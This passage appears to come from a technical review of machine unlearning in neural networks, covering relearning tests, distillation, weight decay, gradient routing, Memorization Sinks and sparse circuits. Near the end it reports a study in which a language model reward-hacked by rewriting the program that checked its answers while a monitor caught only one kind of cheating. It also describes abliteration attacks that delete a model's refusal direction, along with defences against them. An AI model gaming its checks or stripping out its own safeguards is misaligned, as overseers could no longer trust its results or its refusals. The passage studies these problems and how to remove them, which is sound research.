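A shortage of movable weights isn't necessary for effective unlearning either. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned a dense network on the retain data with a penalty on absolute weights, without deleting any. When the penalty started high and gradually decreased, error on a random forget set came within 0.1 percentage points of the retrained network's. The same approach largely removed the backdoor. All the weights could move, so the penalty probably worked by shrinking those that the retain data didn't maintain, as weight decay does to a dormant behaviour. The language-model experiments, in which fewer movable weights went with worse forgetting, also count against the idea that a shortage of movable weights helps unlearning.

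The role of lower redundancy is harder to judge, because none of these experiments measured how many weights or components the forgotten class depended on. Iterative magnitude pruning, which alternates between deleting weights and retraining, gave no benefit, and its unlearning scores got worse as sparsity increased. This counts against any explanation based on sparsity alone. Jia and colleagues suggest that repeated training on the forget data influences which weights survive, and that the sparse structure therefore retains some of what the network should forget.

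Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning*, offer evidence for such an influence. They pruned 60% of ResNet-18's weights, once after training on all the data and once after training without 5% of it, and only about 58% of the pruned weights were the same. But if that figure is the share of one set found in the other, two random selections of 60% would overlap by about 60%. Two training runs on identical data might therefore differ just as much. Xiao and colleagues also found that small changes in how they set up a membership-inference test could produce almost any score, which casts some doubt on that part of Jia and colleagues' average gap.

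The one-weight and three-weight networks suggest a fourth explanation, that pruning helped by increasing entanglement, since it left less room to store the forgotten class separately from the others. Training on the retain data would then overwrite more of the forgotten class, which would explain why fine-tuning benefited most. Greater entanglement would also explain why gradient ascent did more harm to the other classes after pruning, and why NPO, which uses the forget data, did worse in sparse language models.

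Influence unlearning fits less well, because it uses the forget data and still improved greatly, with little extra damage to the other classes. Freezing the weights that pruning would delete, at their current values, would help distinguish between the explanations. The frozen network would have as few trainable weights as the pruned one but would keep whatever the dense network had stored in the frozen weights.

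## Does a removed behaviour come back?

A relearning test can help show whether a network that no longer recites the phone number has lost it or merely stopped reciting it.

### Reading a relearning curve

The researcher measures the behaviour every few steps, both in the network after removal and in a control that never had it. The second column below shows a hypothetical return of the behaviour, to compare with two possible controls.

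| Training steps | Network after removal | Slow control | Fast control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 50% | 2% | 45% |
| 50 | 90% | 25% | 91% |
| 200 | 95% | 90% | 95% |

If the control is slow, it learns almost nothing in ten steps of training. The other network probably didn't learn half the behaviour in those steps either, so most of what it can do at step 10 must have survived the removal. If the control is fast, the other network's curve shows only that the behaviour is easy to learn. By step 200 even the slow control has nearly caught up, so a researcher who measured only at the end would miss the leftover knowledge.

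Some tests retrain on data that don't contain the removed behaviour. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) notes that, ideally, a network retrained from scratch without the forget data would not pick up the behaviour from such training. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that it sometimes does. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small language model released before the TOFU benchmark existed, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly, although it had never seen the answers. They attribute the increase to accidental patterns in the benchmark.

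This weakens the test that *Unlearning That Lasts* used, which retrains a network on some forgotten topics and tests it on the others. Correct answers on those other topics are evidence of leftover knowledge only if a network that never had the knowledge improves less after the same retraining.

The control also has to resemble the treated network in every other way. A network with random weights learns most things slowly, so almost any trained network will learn the behaviour faster, whether or not it ever had it before.

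A slow return is harder to interpret than a fast one. Suppose a weight of 1.0 produces the phone number and unlearning adds a second weight of −2.0, so the signal, which is their sum, is −1.0. If each training step raises both weights by 0.01, the signal takes 75 steps to get back to 0.5. A control network with both weights at zero takes 25. The treated network takes three times as long to relearn the number, even though unlearning left the original weight intact.

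*UNO* (2025) fine-tuned image generators for 50 steps on 20 examples of a forgotten class. Every unlearned generator recovered less of the class than the retrained control on handwritten digits, but more on photographs of faces. The digit generators may have forgotten the class thoroughly, or the fine-tuning may have had to undo a strong suppression first.

Feng and colleagues found that forgotten answers tended to return after fewer examples when the retraining data had the same format as the unlearning data. A behaviour that returns slowly in one test may therefore return quickly in another that uses different retraining data.

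### Where a pruned concept regrew

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, followed a concept through pruning and retraining in the early language models DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2. They fine-tuned each model to label the names of people, places and organisations in text. They then ranked its neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the model on the labelling task.

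The table gives F1 scores for labelling names of all kinds. F1 combines the share of labels that are right with the share of names found, and a perfect score is 1.

| Stage | DistilBERT, top-ranked half | DistilGPT2, top-ranked half | DistilGPT2, random half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| 2 passes of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
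| 8 passes of retraining | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

Deleting half of DistilBERT's neurons cut its score by about 95% on place names and 96% on names in general, so the damage wasn't specific to places. The model regained nearly all of its performance after two passes through the data. DistilGPT2 is a poor example of regrowth, because deleting its top-ranked neurons did much less damage than deleting random ones. The top-ranked neurons were evidently ones the model could do without. Since the random control used DistilGPT2, it can't show whether DistilBERT collapsed because of which neurons it lost or how many.

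The retrained DistilBERT relied more on its middle layers. Before pruning, 22% of the neurons that responded most distinctively to place names were in the last layer, compared with 9% after retraining. Layer 4's share rose from 14% to 20%. In GPT-2, these neurons were spread fairly evenly across the layers after retraining. The figures for DistilGPT2 are unreliable, because the paper gives the last layer's share in the intact model as 26% in one table and 7% in another. The measure also only ranks neurons, so some will rank highest even in a model that hardly represents places.

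The neurons that took over had often responded to related words before. One neuron in DistilBERT originally responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian", among other words, and after two passes it also responded to "Maltese" and "Damascus". Lo and colleagues suggest that such neurons were "primed" to relearn the concept, but they caution that the scores vary too widely to establish a definite link.

To bring the concept back, retraining must have built a new mechanism or repaired a partial one, probably from neurons that already carried related information. A working backup copy would have kept the score up without any retraining, as the standby heads in GPT-2 small did. DistilBERT scored 0.034 before retraining, so nothing in the remaining half could handle the concept alone.

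It is unknown how much what survived the pruning helped the model relearn the task, because the experiment has no control that never learned it. The original DistilBERT, with the same neurons deleted before its first fine-tuning, would be a suitable control. The intact model had learned the task in three passes, so recovering it in two isn't clearly faster than learning it for the first time. The retraining data also gave the model thousands of labelled place names to learn from. The result therefore shows only that half a network can learn this task quickly.

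### Same outputs, different weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, ran a more decisive test by comparing networks that gave the same outputs but had different training histories. They trained a language model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model of the same design on only the English text. The second model is the control because it never learned Korean.

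They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one on both languages, using distillation. Distillation adjusts the weights of one network, the student, so that it gives every possible next token the same probability as another network, the teacher, does. The loss measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities. A second student with random starting weights received the same training. Both students' losses fell close to zero, so judging by their outputs alone, the two had unlearned Korean about as well as any method could.

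Lee and colleagues then trained all three networks on Korean for 500 steps at each of ten learning rates and took the strongest recovery at each point. The student that had started from the bilingual model's weights relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model, while the fresh student relearned it at close to the English-only model's speed. The difference appeared at every learning rate, and also in a model with 300 million weights where the aim was to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

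This comparison works because the fresh student received nothing from the bilingual model's weights. If fast relearning were due to the data, the network's design or how easy the behaviour is to learn, the fresh student would have learned quickly too. The student with the old weights had also had more training in total, which might make a network learn faster in general. But the most likely explanation is that the old weights still held much of what produces Korean, even though the outputs no longer showed it. Kodama and colleagues found the same result on a much smaller scale in pattern-recognising networks.

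Lee and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1 in the language experiment and none in the arithmetic one, and the old weights kept their advantage in both. This is weak evidence about the effect of decay, because the tasks differed and the distillation was short. At the published settings, decay would have shrunk an unused weight by only a few percent.

A perfect teacher isn't available in practice, so Lee and colleagues suppressed the behaviour with ordinary unlearning methods, including GradDiff and RMU, and distilled the result into a fresh network. The fresh networks always relearned the behaviour more slowly than the unlearned networks they imitated, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a network trained on filtered data. The result was weakest for RMU on arithmetic. The teacher there still got 6.8% of multiplication and division problems right, and its accuracy on the problems it was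 supposed to keep solving had dropped to 62%, so distillation could pass on more of the unwanted skill and less of the wanted one.

They also varied how much of the old network survived. Before distillation, they replaced the suppressed weights with

(1 − α) × old weights + α × β × random noise

where α sets how much of the old weights to remove and β sets the strength of the noise. Larger values of α made the behaviour return more slowly but required more distillation to repair the network. For Korean, even α = 0.2 helped noticeably, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. The strongest settings matched retraining on filtered data with 60% to 80% of its computation. This graded response is further evidence that the old weights were responsible for the fast return.

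The noise mattered much less than the shrinking. Lee and colleagues also tested the 2-billion-weight Gemma 2 model without noise, reducing every weight by a quarter before distillation. Hazardous knowledge then returned more slowly than after unlearning alone, but the model's general exam score fell by about 5%. Other methods achieved similar trade-offs. Shrinking every weight and then training back only the wanted outputs is close to what weight decay does during continued training. At the language-model settings used earlier (a learning rate of 0.0003 and decay of 0.1), decay would take about 9,600 steps to shrink an unused weight by a quarter.

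Redundancy does little to protect a behaviour from distillation into a fresh network. Pruning has to find every weight that supports the behaviour, including backups that do nothing while the main mechanism works. A fresh student copies only what affects the teacher's outputs, so it does not copy idle backups. However, distillation takes nearly as much compute as training a new model.

These experiments also show why matching the retrained network's outputs is not a sufficient standard for unlearning. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) proposes also comparing the unlearned network's internal activity with the retrained network's, and checking whether any remaining difference is random or has a pattern.

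### Fast suppression and slow erasure

If a suppressed behaviour remains in the weights, further training on other data may eventually erase it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, measured how long this takes. They trained a model with 34 million weights on text that mixed English and French sentences, then fine-tuned it on English alone for 100,000 steps.

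French almost vanished from the model's writing well before step 100. To see whether the model could still process French, Luo and colleagues compared its internal activity on real sentences and on the same words in scrambled order. A model that has lost a language responds to both in much the same way. The model began to do this with French only after about step 100. Until then, French sentences also helped the model predict what came next as much as English ones did.

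They then returned the model to bilingual training from several points in the fine-tuning. From step 100, it recovered its French almost immediately. From step 1,000 or later, it took far longer, nearly as long as a model trained only on English. The English-only model still learned French faster than a network with random weights, since the two languages have much in common. A comparison with only the random network would therefore have greatly overstated how much French the late checkpoints retained.

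In runs without weight decay, suppression was also followed by loss of the internal representations. The decay in the other runs was too weak to have caused the early loss. At a learning rate of 0.00006 and decay of 0.1, an unused weight shrinks by only 0.6% in 1,000 steps, although it would shrink by 45% over the full 100,000. Each language setting had only one fine-tuning run, and Luo and colleagues don't report relearning speed for the runs without decay.

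They attribute the slow loss mainly to noise. Each training step uses a small random batch, so it pushes the weights in a slightly different direction from the last step. A weight that moves by η at every step travels ηt in t steps if the direction stays the same, but typically only η√t if the direction is random. Moving a distance d therefore takes d/η steps under a steady push but (d/η)² steps under noise. Tripling the learning rate triples η, which should make the steady change three times as fast and the noisy one nine times as fast.

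Luo and colleagues tested this on an artificial grammar in which every symbol had six interchangeable expansions. Fine-tuning kept only three of the six. The model soon stopped producing the deleted expansions, but it took orders of magnitude longer to lose the ability to interpret them. At three learning rates, the timing of both changes matched the two formulas. The ability to interpret the deleted expansions followed the same course when the researchers changed the training loss to stop penalising expansions already suppressed, so its erasure was not a continuation of the suppression.

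### Does weight decay finish the job?

In the same grammar, weight decay did speed up the erasure. Decay shrinks weights substantially over about 1/(ηλ) steps. If this was less time than noise needed, the model lost its representation of the deleted expansions after roughly that many steps; otherwise, noise erased the representation first and decay made little difference. Decay did not affect how quickly the model stopped producing the expansions. Pulling the weights towards their original values instead of towards zero delayed the erasure, and a strong enough pull prevented it.

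Weight decay can erase a suppressed behaviour, but usually not within a short fine-tuning run. With λ = 0.1, the timescale of decay, 1/(ηλ), is 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001 and a million steps at 0.00001. A model fine-tuned for a few thousand steps at these rates will stop showing the behaviour long before decay removes the weights that support it.

Relearning the grammar's deleted expansions became slower before the internal representations had visibly faded. The longer fine-tuning lasted, the less probable these expansions became and the more steps they took to relearn. Expansions at the lowest of the grammar's four levels always took longer to relearn than to learn from random weights. Those at the three higher levels were at first relearned much faster than from random weights, but after very long fine-tuning only the top level kept this advantage. These times come from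 a single run, and a network trained only on the kept expansions would have been a better control than a randomly initialised one.

Luo and colleagues did not test what the noise explanation implies for shared behaviours. If each weight behind the phone number drifts independently at the same rate, the changes in ten weights partly cancel, but their sum still typically grows √10 times as large as the change in one weight. The table shows how long typical drift takes to bring the signal down to 0.5, relative to a single weight.

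| Arrangement | Drop needed | Time until a typical drift is this large |
|---|---|---|
| One weight of 1.0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ten weights of 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Ten copies of 1.0 | 9.5 | about 36 |

Sharing a behaviour across weights makes it fade sooner under noise, whereas storing full copies of it makes it last much longer. This is a simplified case, because drift can raise the signal as well as lower it, and weights in a real network don't drift independently.

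Slow erasure isn't selective either. Noise and decay act on everything the current data don't maintain, including abilities the developer wants to keep but left out of the fine-tuning data. In the bilingual model, only French was missing from that data. Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned two code-writing models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, to use only certain formatting styles, and found the same two-stage pattern only in some cases.

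## Can training decide in advance how removable a behaviour is?

Most of the experiments so far looked for the weights behind a behaviour in a network that was already trained, which made failed removals hard to interpret. Several research groups have avoided this problem by changing the training to control where the network stores a behaviour, then measuring how well deleting those weights removes it.

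### Sending a behaviour to chosen weights

Gradient routing, introduced in *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), changes how training computes its updates so that chosen data changes only chosen weights. The network still processes every text with all its weights. But when the gradient flows back, a mask multiplies parts of it by zero, so the text can't change the weights those parts would have updated. After training, the researcher deletes the weights set aside for the behaviour.

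Suppose the phone-number signal is the sum of two weights, a and b, which both start at zero and have inputs of 1. Ordinary training raises each to 0.5. If texts containing the number can change only a, training raises a to 1.0 and leaves b at zero, so deleting a removes the whole signal. Weight decay can't produce an equal split in this case, because no gradient raises b.

Routing can work even if some copies of the number have no label. An unlabelled copy changes both weights, so b receives only some of the updates that a receives. The table compares this with filtering, which leaves the labelled copies out of training.

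| Copies without a label | Signal left after routing and deleting a | Signal after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 1.0 |

Filtering fails here because the network eventually learns the number from whatever copies remain. With routing, a supplies most of the signal, which leaves less for b to learn, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Slight weight decay doesn't change the proportions under plain gradient descent, because each weight settles at a size proportional to the gradient it receives.

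The researchers tested the idea on a language model with 28 million weights, trained on children's stories. They tried to remove its ability to predict stories that mentioned trees or forests, which made up a fifth of the data. They added neurons to certain layers, routed selected words from those stories to the new neurons, deleted these neurons, and briefly fine-tuned the model on the other stories. When all the unwanted stories were labelled, filtering them out of the training data was the most robust to retraining on 64 of them. When only some were labelled, routing beat filtering both before and after retraining. But the more data they routed, the worse the model became at predicting the other stories.

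One experiment, in a model with 700 million weights, routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. The table shows how much the loss rose.

| Stage | Virology text | General web text |
|---|---|---|
| After deleting the neurons | +1.69 | +1.94 |
| After repair on web text and retraining on two virology texts | +0.18 | +0.03 |

Deleting the neurons at first hurt performance on general text more than on virology, so the rest of the network had come to depend on them. Only 32 steps of fine-tuning repaired most of this damage. The remaining difference suggests that some virology knowledge was gone, but a network never trained on virology would have been a better comparison.

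### Why separated weights still depend on each other

In their experiments on memorised stories, Ghosal and colleagues tested a stricter separation, in which repeated stories could change only one group of neurons, the memorisation neurons, and all other stories could change only the rest, the general neurons. Even before any deletion, the model predicted new stories much worse than an ordinary model did. The researchers attribute this to the general neurons learning nothing from the repeated stories. Deleting the memorisation neurons made the predictions even worse, and the deletion did more damage the longer the model had trained.

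The mask blocks a neuron's updates but not its output, so training adjusts the general neurons to fit whatever the memorisation neurons add. Suppose a memorisation neuron adds 0.3 to the output on an ordinary text whose target is 0.8. Training adjusts the general neurons to supply the other 0.5. Deleting the memorisation neuron leaves an output of 0.5, whereas general neurons trained without it would have supplied the full 0.8. Ghosal and colleagues call this co-adaptation.

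The gap takes time to develop. If each training step removes 1% of the remaining error, the general neurons fall short by 0.19 after 100 steps and by almost the full 0.3 after 1,000.

Ghosal and colleagues also offer a theorem for a two-layer linear network in which only the second layer learns. They claim that, N steps after the network last saw the memorised text, deletion leaves its output on an input x at least this far from that of a network that never saw the text:

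N × γ × (1 − γ)^N × c² × |x|

Here γ is the step size and c is the smallest similarity between any two texts. The paper describes this gap as growing throughout training, but the formula peaks at about N = 1/γ steps and then falls towards zero. With γ = 0.01, the part that depends on N is 0.37 at 100 steps and 0.0004 at 1,000.

The proof also wrongly assumes that any combination x of the training inputs has a similarity of at least c × |x| to each of them. For inputs (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), c is 0.6, but (0, 1) is a combination of the two and has a similarity of 0 to the first. The bound therefore can't hold for every input. The mechanism is still sound, as the 0.3 example shows, and it depends on the memorisation neurons being active on ordinary texts.

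### Memorization Sinks

Ghosal and colleagues' own method, Memorization Sinks, keeps the memorisation neurons switched off most of the time. It works as follows:

1. Most neurons in each layer are shared and stay on for every text. The others, called sinks, form a pool. In the main experiment, 70% were shared.
2. Each text has an identity number that determines which sinks are on, 30% of the pool in the main experiment. A repeated text gets the same sinks every time.
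3. Training updates every neuron that is on, so the shared neurons also learn from repeated texts.
4. After training, the researcher deletes all the sinks.

The shared neurons can also memorise a repeated text, but other texts partly overwrite that memory before the text appears again. The sinks lose less because they are off for most of those other texts. Suppose each appearance adds 0.5 to the phone-number signal in the shared neurons and 0.5 to the signal in the sinks, and each of the 39 texts before the next appearance removes 0.01 from whichever neurons are on. The shared neurons lose 0.39 and keep 0.11. The sinks are on for about 12 of the 39 texts, so they lose about 0.12 and keep 0.38. Deleting the sinks therefore removes more than three quarters of the remaining signal. General patterns stay in the shared neurons because other texts keep reinforcing them.

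This method spreads each text across many neurons. The model had 24 layers of 4,096 neurons, so nearly 9,000 sink neurons were on for any one text. Deletion works because the researcher knows where the sinks are and the shared neurons have learned to work without any particular set of sinks. A behaviour can therefore be widely spread and still easy to delete.

On the TinyStories dataset of children's stories, the model without its sinks predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model, and better than one trained without the repeated stories. An ordinary model's loss on the repeated stories was close to zero. Deleting the sinks raised the loss on those stories to about 66% of the loss of a model that had never memorised them. The method therefore removed much of the memorisation, though less than retraining would, and it damaged general ability less than either way of pruning an ordinary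 model.

Ghosal and colleagues then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, mostly on web text, with 5,000 children's stories mixed in. Deleting the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. Performance on new stories was at least as good as that of a model that saw each story only once. The ordinary models and the models with sinks used the same weight decay of 0.1, so decay can't explain why memorised text was easier to remove from one kind of model than from the other.

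The method depends on consistent identity numbers. When Ghosal and colleagues gave repeated stories a wrong number 10% of the time, the sinks still isolated most of the memorisation, but at 50% they isolated it much less effectively. Isolation also broke down when 70% of the sinks were active for each text, because other texts then overwrote the sinks more often.

In the larger models, a formula computed each document's number from its exact tokens, so a copy with one changed word would count as a new text. The method also can't easily remove a single passage, because deleting its sinks would delete, on average, 30% of those used by every other text. Smaller models lost more general ability. Ghosal and colleagues did not test how quickly retraining brings back the memorised stories.

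### Larger networks with removable parts

Later versions of gradient routing reduce co-adaptation by sometimes switching off the network's removable part during training, so that the rest has to work without it. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia. Training on biology articles could change only one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. These components were switched off for a tenth of the other articles.

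After deleting the components, they retrained the model on a mixture of biology and other articles. The table shows how long different models took to reach the biology loss of a model trained on everything.

| Model | Retraining steps |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model after unlearning with RMU | 50 |
| Trained without biology articles | 325 |
| Trained without biology and related subjects | 350 |
| Trained with routing, then deletion | 350 |

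The two filtered models are good controls because neither trained on biology articles. Measured this way, the routed model had as little biology left as they did. All four models had the same weight decay in their original training, but the RMU model relearned biology in a seventh of the time the routed model took.

But the routed model had never learned biology well. Even before deletion, an ordinary model could match its biology loss with 85% less computation. Much of its slow relearning may therefore be due to routing preventing learning, rather than deletion removing what the model had learned. With looser masks, matching the routed model's loss took 30% less computation before deletion and 88% less after it, compared with 95% less for the model trained without biology articles. The version with looser masks is better evidence of removal, but the relearning test used the stricter masks.

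Routing also worsened performance on related subjects. After deletion, the strictly routed model's loss on medicine, chemistry and environmental science matched that of an ordinary model trained with 38% less computation. Leaving only biology articles out of the training data was equivalent to a 7% reduction in computation. On general knowledge, routing was equivalent to a reduction of about 5%.

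In a separate experiment on English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues found direct evidence of absorption. Spanish text produced proportionally larger gradients in the routed weights than in the others, even with no mask applied. When a fifth of the Spanish text had no label, deleting the routed weights left a 64-million-weight model about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on under 1% of that unlabelled text. Less Spanish leaked into the remaining weights as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

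In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended routing to models with up to 5 billion weights. They gave each sensitive topic its own small module of neurons, which a developer can switch on or off separately. In a small story-writing model, text on a removable topic always updated that topic's module but updated the core network only 30% of the time. On ordinary stories, the core trained with no module in half of the batches and with a randomly chosen module in the rest.

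Each model's score is the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. Topics whose modules were on scored 0.95, compared with 0.96 for separate models trained on filtered data. One removed topic scored 0.61, compared with 0.65 for a model that had never trained on it. Even complete removal would not bring the score near zero, because other stories teach much of what the topic requires.

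Roland and colleagues report that a routed model with 800 million weights resisted relearning removed subjects, such as virology and cybersecurity, about as well as models trained on filtered data. Routed models stayed close to filtered ones at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. The gap between filtered and ordinary models on the removed subjects widened with size, so removal was no less effective in larger networks.

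Routing can also remove unwanted behaviours. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training by cheating. The 8-billion-weight Qwen3 was trained on number puzzles, where it could cheat by rewriting the program that checked its answer. A monitor detected only one kind of cheating. Training on flagged attempts updated only a removable set of added neurons, while training on other attempts updated both this set and a permanent one.

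Before deletion, the model cheated in the detectable way on up to 38% of attempts. After deletion, it almost never cheated in any way, and it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before this training. Ward and colleagues also trained a control with the same added neurons but let every attempt update both sets, and it still cheated on about 22% of attempts after the same deletion. The difference must come mainly from where training stored the habit, not from the loss of the extra neurons.

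### Fewer weights and smaller circuits

Routing requires some examples of the behaviour during training. A more general approach limits how many weights the network can use for anything. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained models in which most weights had to be zero. For each of several simple tasks, they then pruned everything the task didn't need, leaving a small circuit that could still perform it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss on general text.

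The restriction limits what the model can do. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes such models as retaining some language ability. The OpenAI comparison matched models by loss, so it doesn't show what an ordinary model of the same size could achieve.

A behaviour with a small circuit can still be hard to remove. If a network contains ten full copies of the behaviour, the smallest working circuit includes only one of them. To test for such backups, the OpenAI researchers also ablated the circuits and left the rest of each network intact. Performance on the tasks fell severely, so no full backup took over.

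This result is evidence that the behaviour can be stopped, but not that stopping it would leave other abilities intact. Making circuits smaller reduces their overlap only if the network shrinks less than they do. If every circuit uses a sixteenth as many weights but the network also has only a sixteenth as many, the average weight still serves the same number of behaviours. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights could be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. This suggests less entanglement, although a weight that can be explained may still be unsafe to delete.

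### Training a behaviour to survive deletion

Dropout switches off random neurons at each training step, which trains the network not to depend on any one neuron. Memorization Sinks also switch neurons off, but they use the same set whenever a text is repeated, which gives that text its own place in the network. This fits Ghosal and colleagues' finding that isolation was weaker when half of the identity numbers were wrong.

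The effect of dropout can be calculated for a linear signal with a target of 1. Let cᵢ be the contribution of neuron i. If each neuron has an independent 50% chance of being off, and training doubles the contributions of the others, the average squared error is

(1 − (c₁ + … + cₙ))² + (c₁² + … + cₙ²)

The second term penalises squared contributions, whereas weight decay penalises squared weights. The difference matters when inputs have unequal strengths. In the earlier example, with one neuron of strength 4 and nine of strength 1, the strong neuron supplied 64% of the signal under weight decay. Under dropout, all ten neurons contribute about 0.09 each, so stopping the recital takes five deletions instead of one.

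Dropout can also favour a signal stronger than the 0.5 threshold requires if training rewards the recital itself and doesn't penalise the excess. The table compares arrangements with inputs of 1.

| Arrangement | Sum of squared weights | Chance of recital during dropout | Deletions needed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight of 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% | 1 |
| Ten weights of 0.1 | 0.1 | 95% | 5 |
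| Ten weights of 0.2 | 0.4 | 99% | 8 |
| Ten weights of 1.0 | 10.0 | 99.9% | 10 |

Full copies are the most reliable, but only by about one percentage point over ten weights of 0.2, and their weight penalty is 25 times as large. Dropout combined with weight decay therefore favours a moderate surplus rather than full copies. This surplus protects against deletion much more than against unlearning. If each unlearning step lowers every weight by 0.01, the recital stops after 15 steps with ten weights of 0.2, compared with 50 steps for a single weight of 1.0.

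Other researchers have tried to make the refusal of harmful requests harder to remove. Refusal in many language models depends strongly on a single direction, so deleting that direction removes much of the behaviour. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) attributes this weakness to refusals being short and alike. The paper describes training models to give longer refusals, each with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical reason, to try to spread the refusal signal more widely.

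The table shows the results before and after deletion of a refusal direction from the specially trained models.

| Model | Refusal score | MMLU score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100 to 92.7 | 46.4 to 41.8 | 16.7 to 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100 to 90.9 | 65.0 to 64.5 | 23.7 to 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 to 96.7 | 59.6 to 54.4 | 26.7 to 49.5 |

Models without the special training lost much more of their refusal. The training clearly made refusal less dependent on the deleted direction, but the scores don't show how many other directions now carry it. The deletion may also have targeted a less important direction than before, which would be a failure of localisation. In the smallest model, deletion hardly reduced refusal but nearly doubled perplexity, so the deleted direction evidently mattered more for ordinary text than for refusal.

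Hiding a behaviour's location is another possible defence. In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) edited finished models to disguise the activity that leads to refusal, then adjusted later weights to preserve the models' original behaviour. After deletion, the defended Llama-3-8B's refusal score was 2.16 points higher than the undefended version's, and the defended Gemma-2-9B's was 14.70 points higher. The larger gain came with more damage to Gemma's general usefulness and did not make the model noticeably safer, because its rate of harmful outputs stayed about the same.
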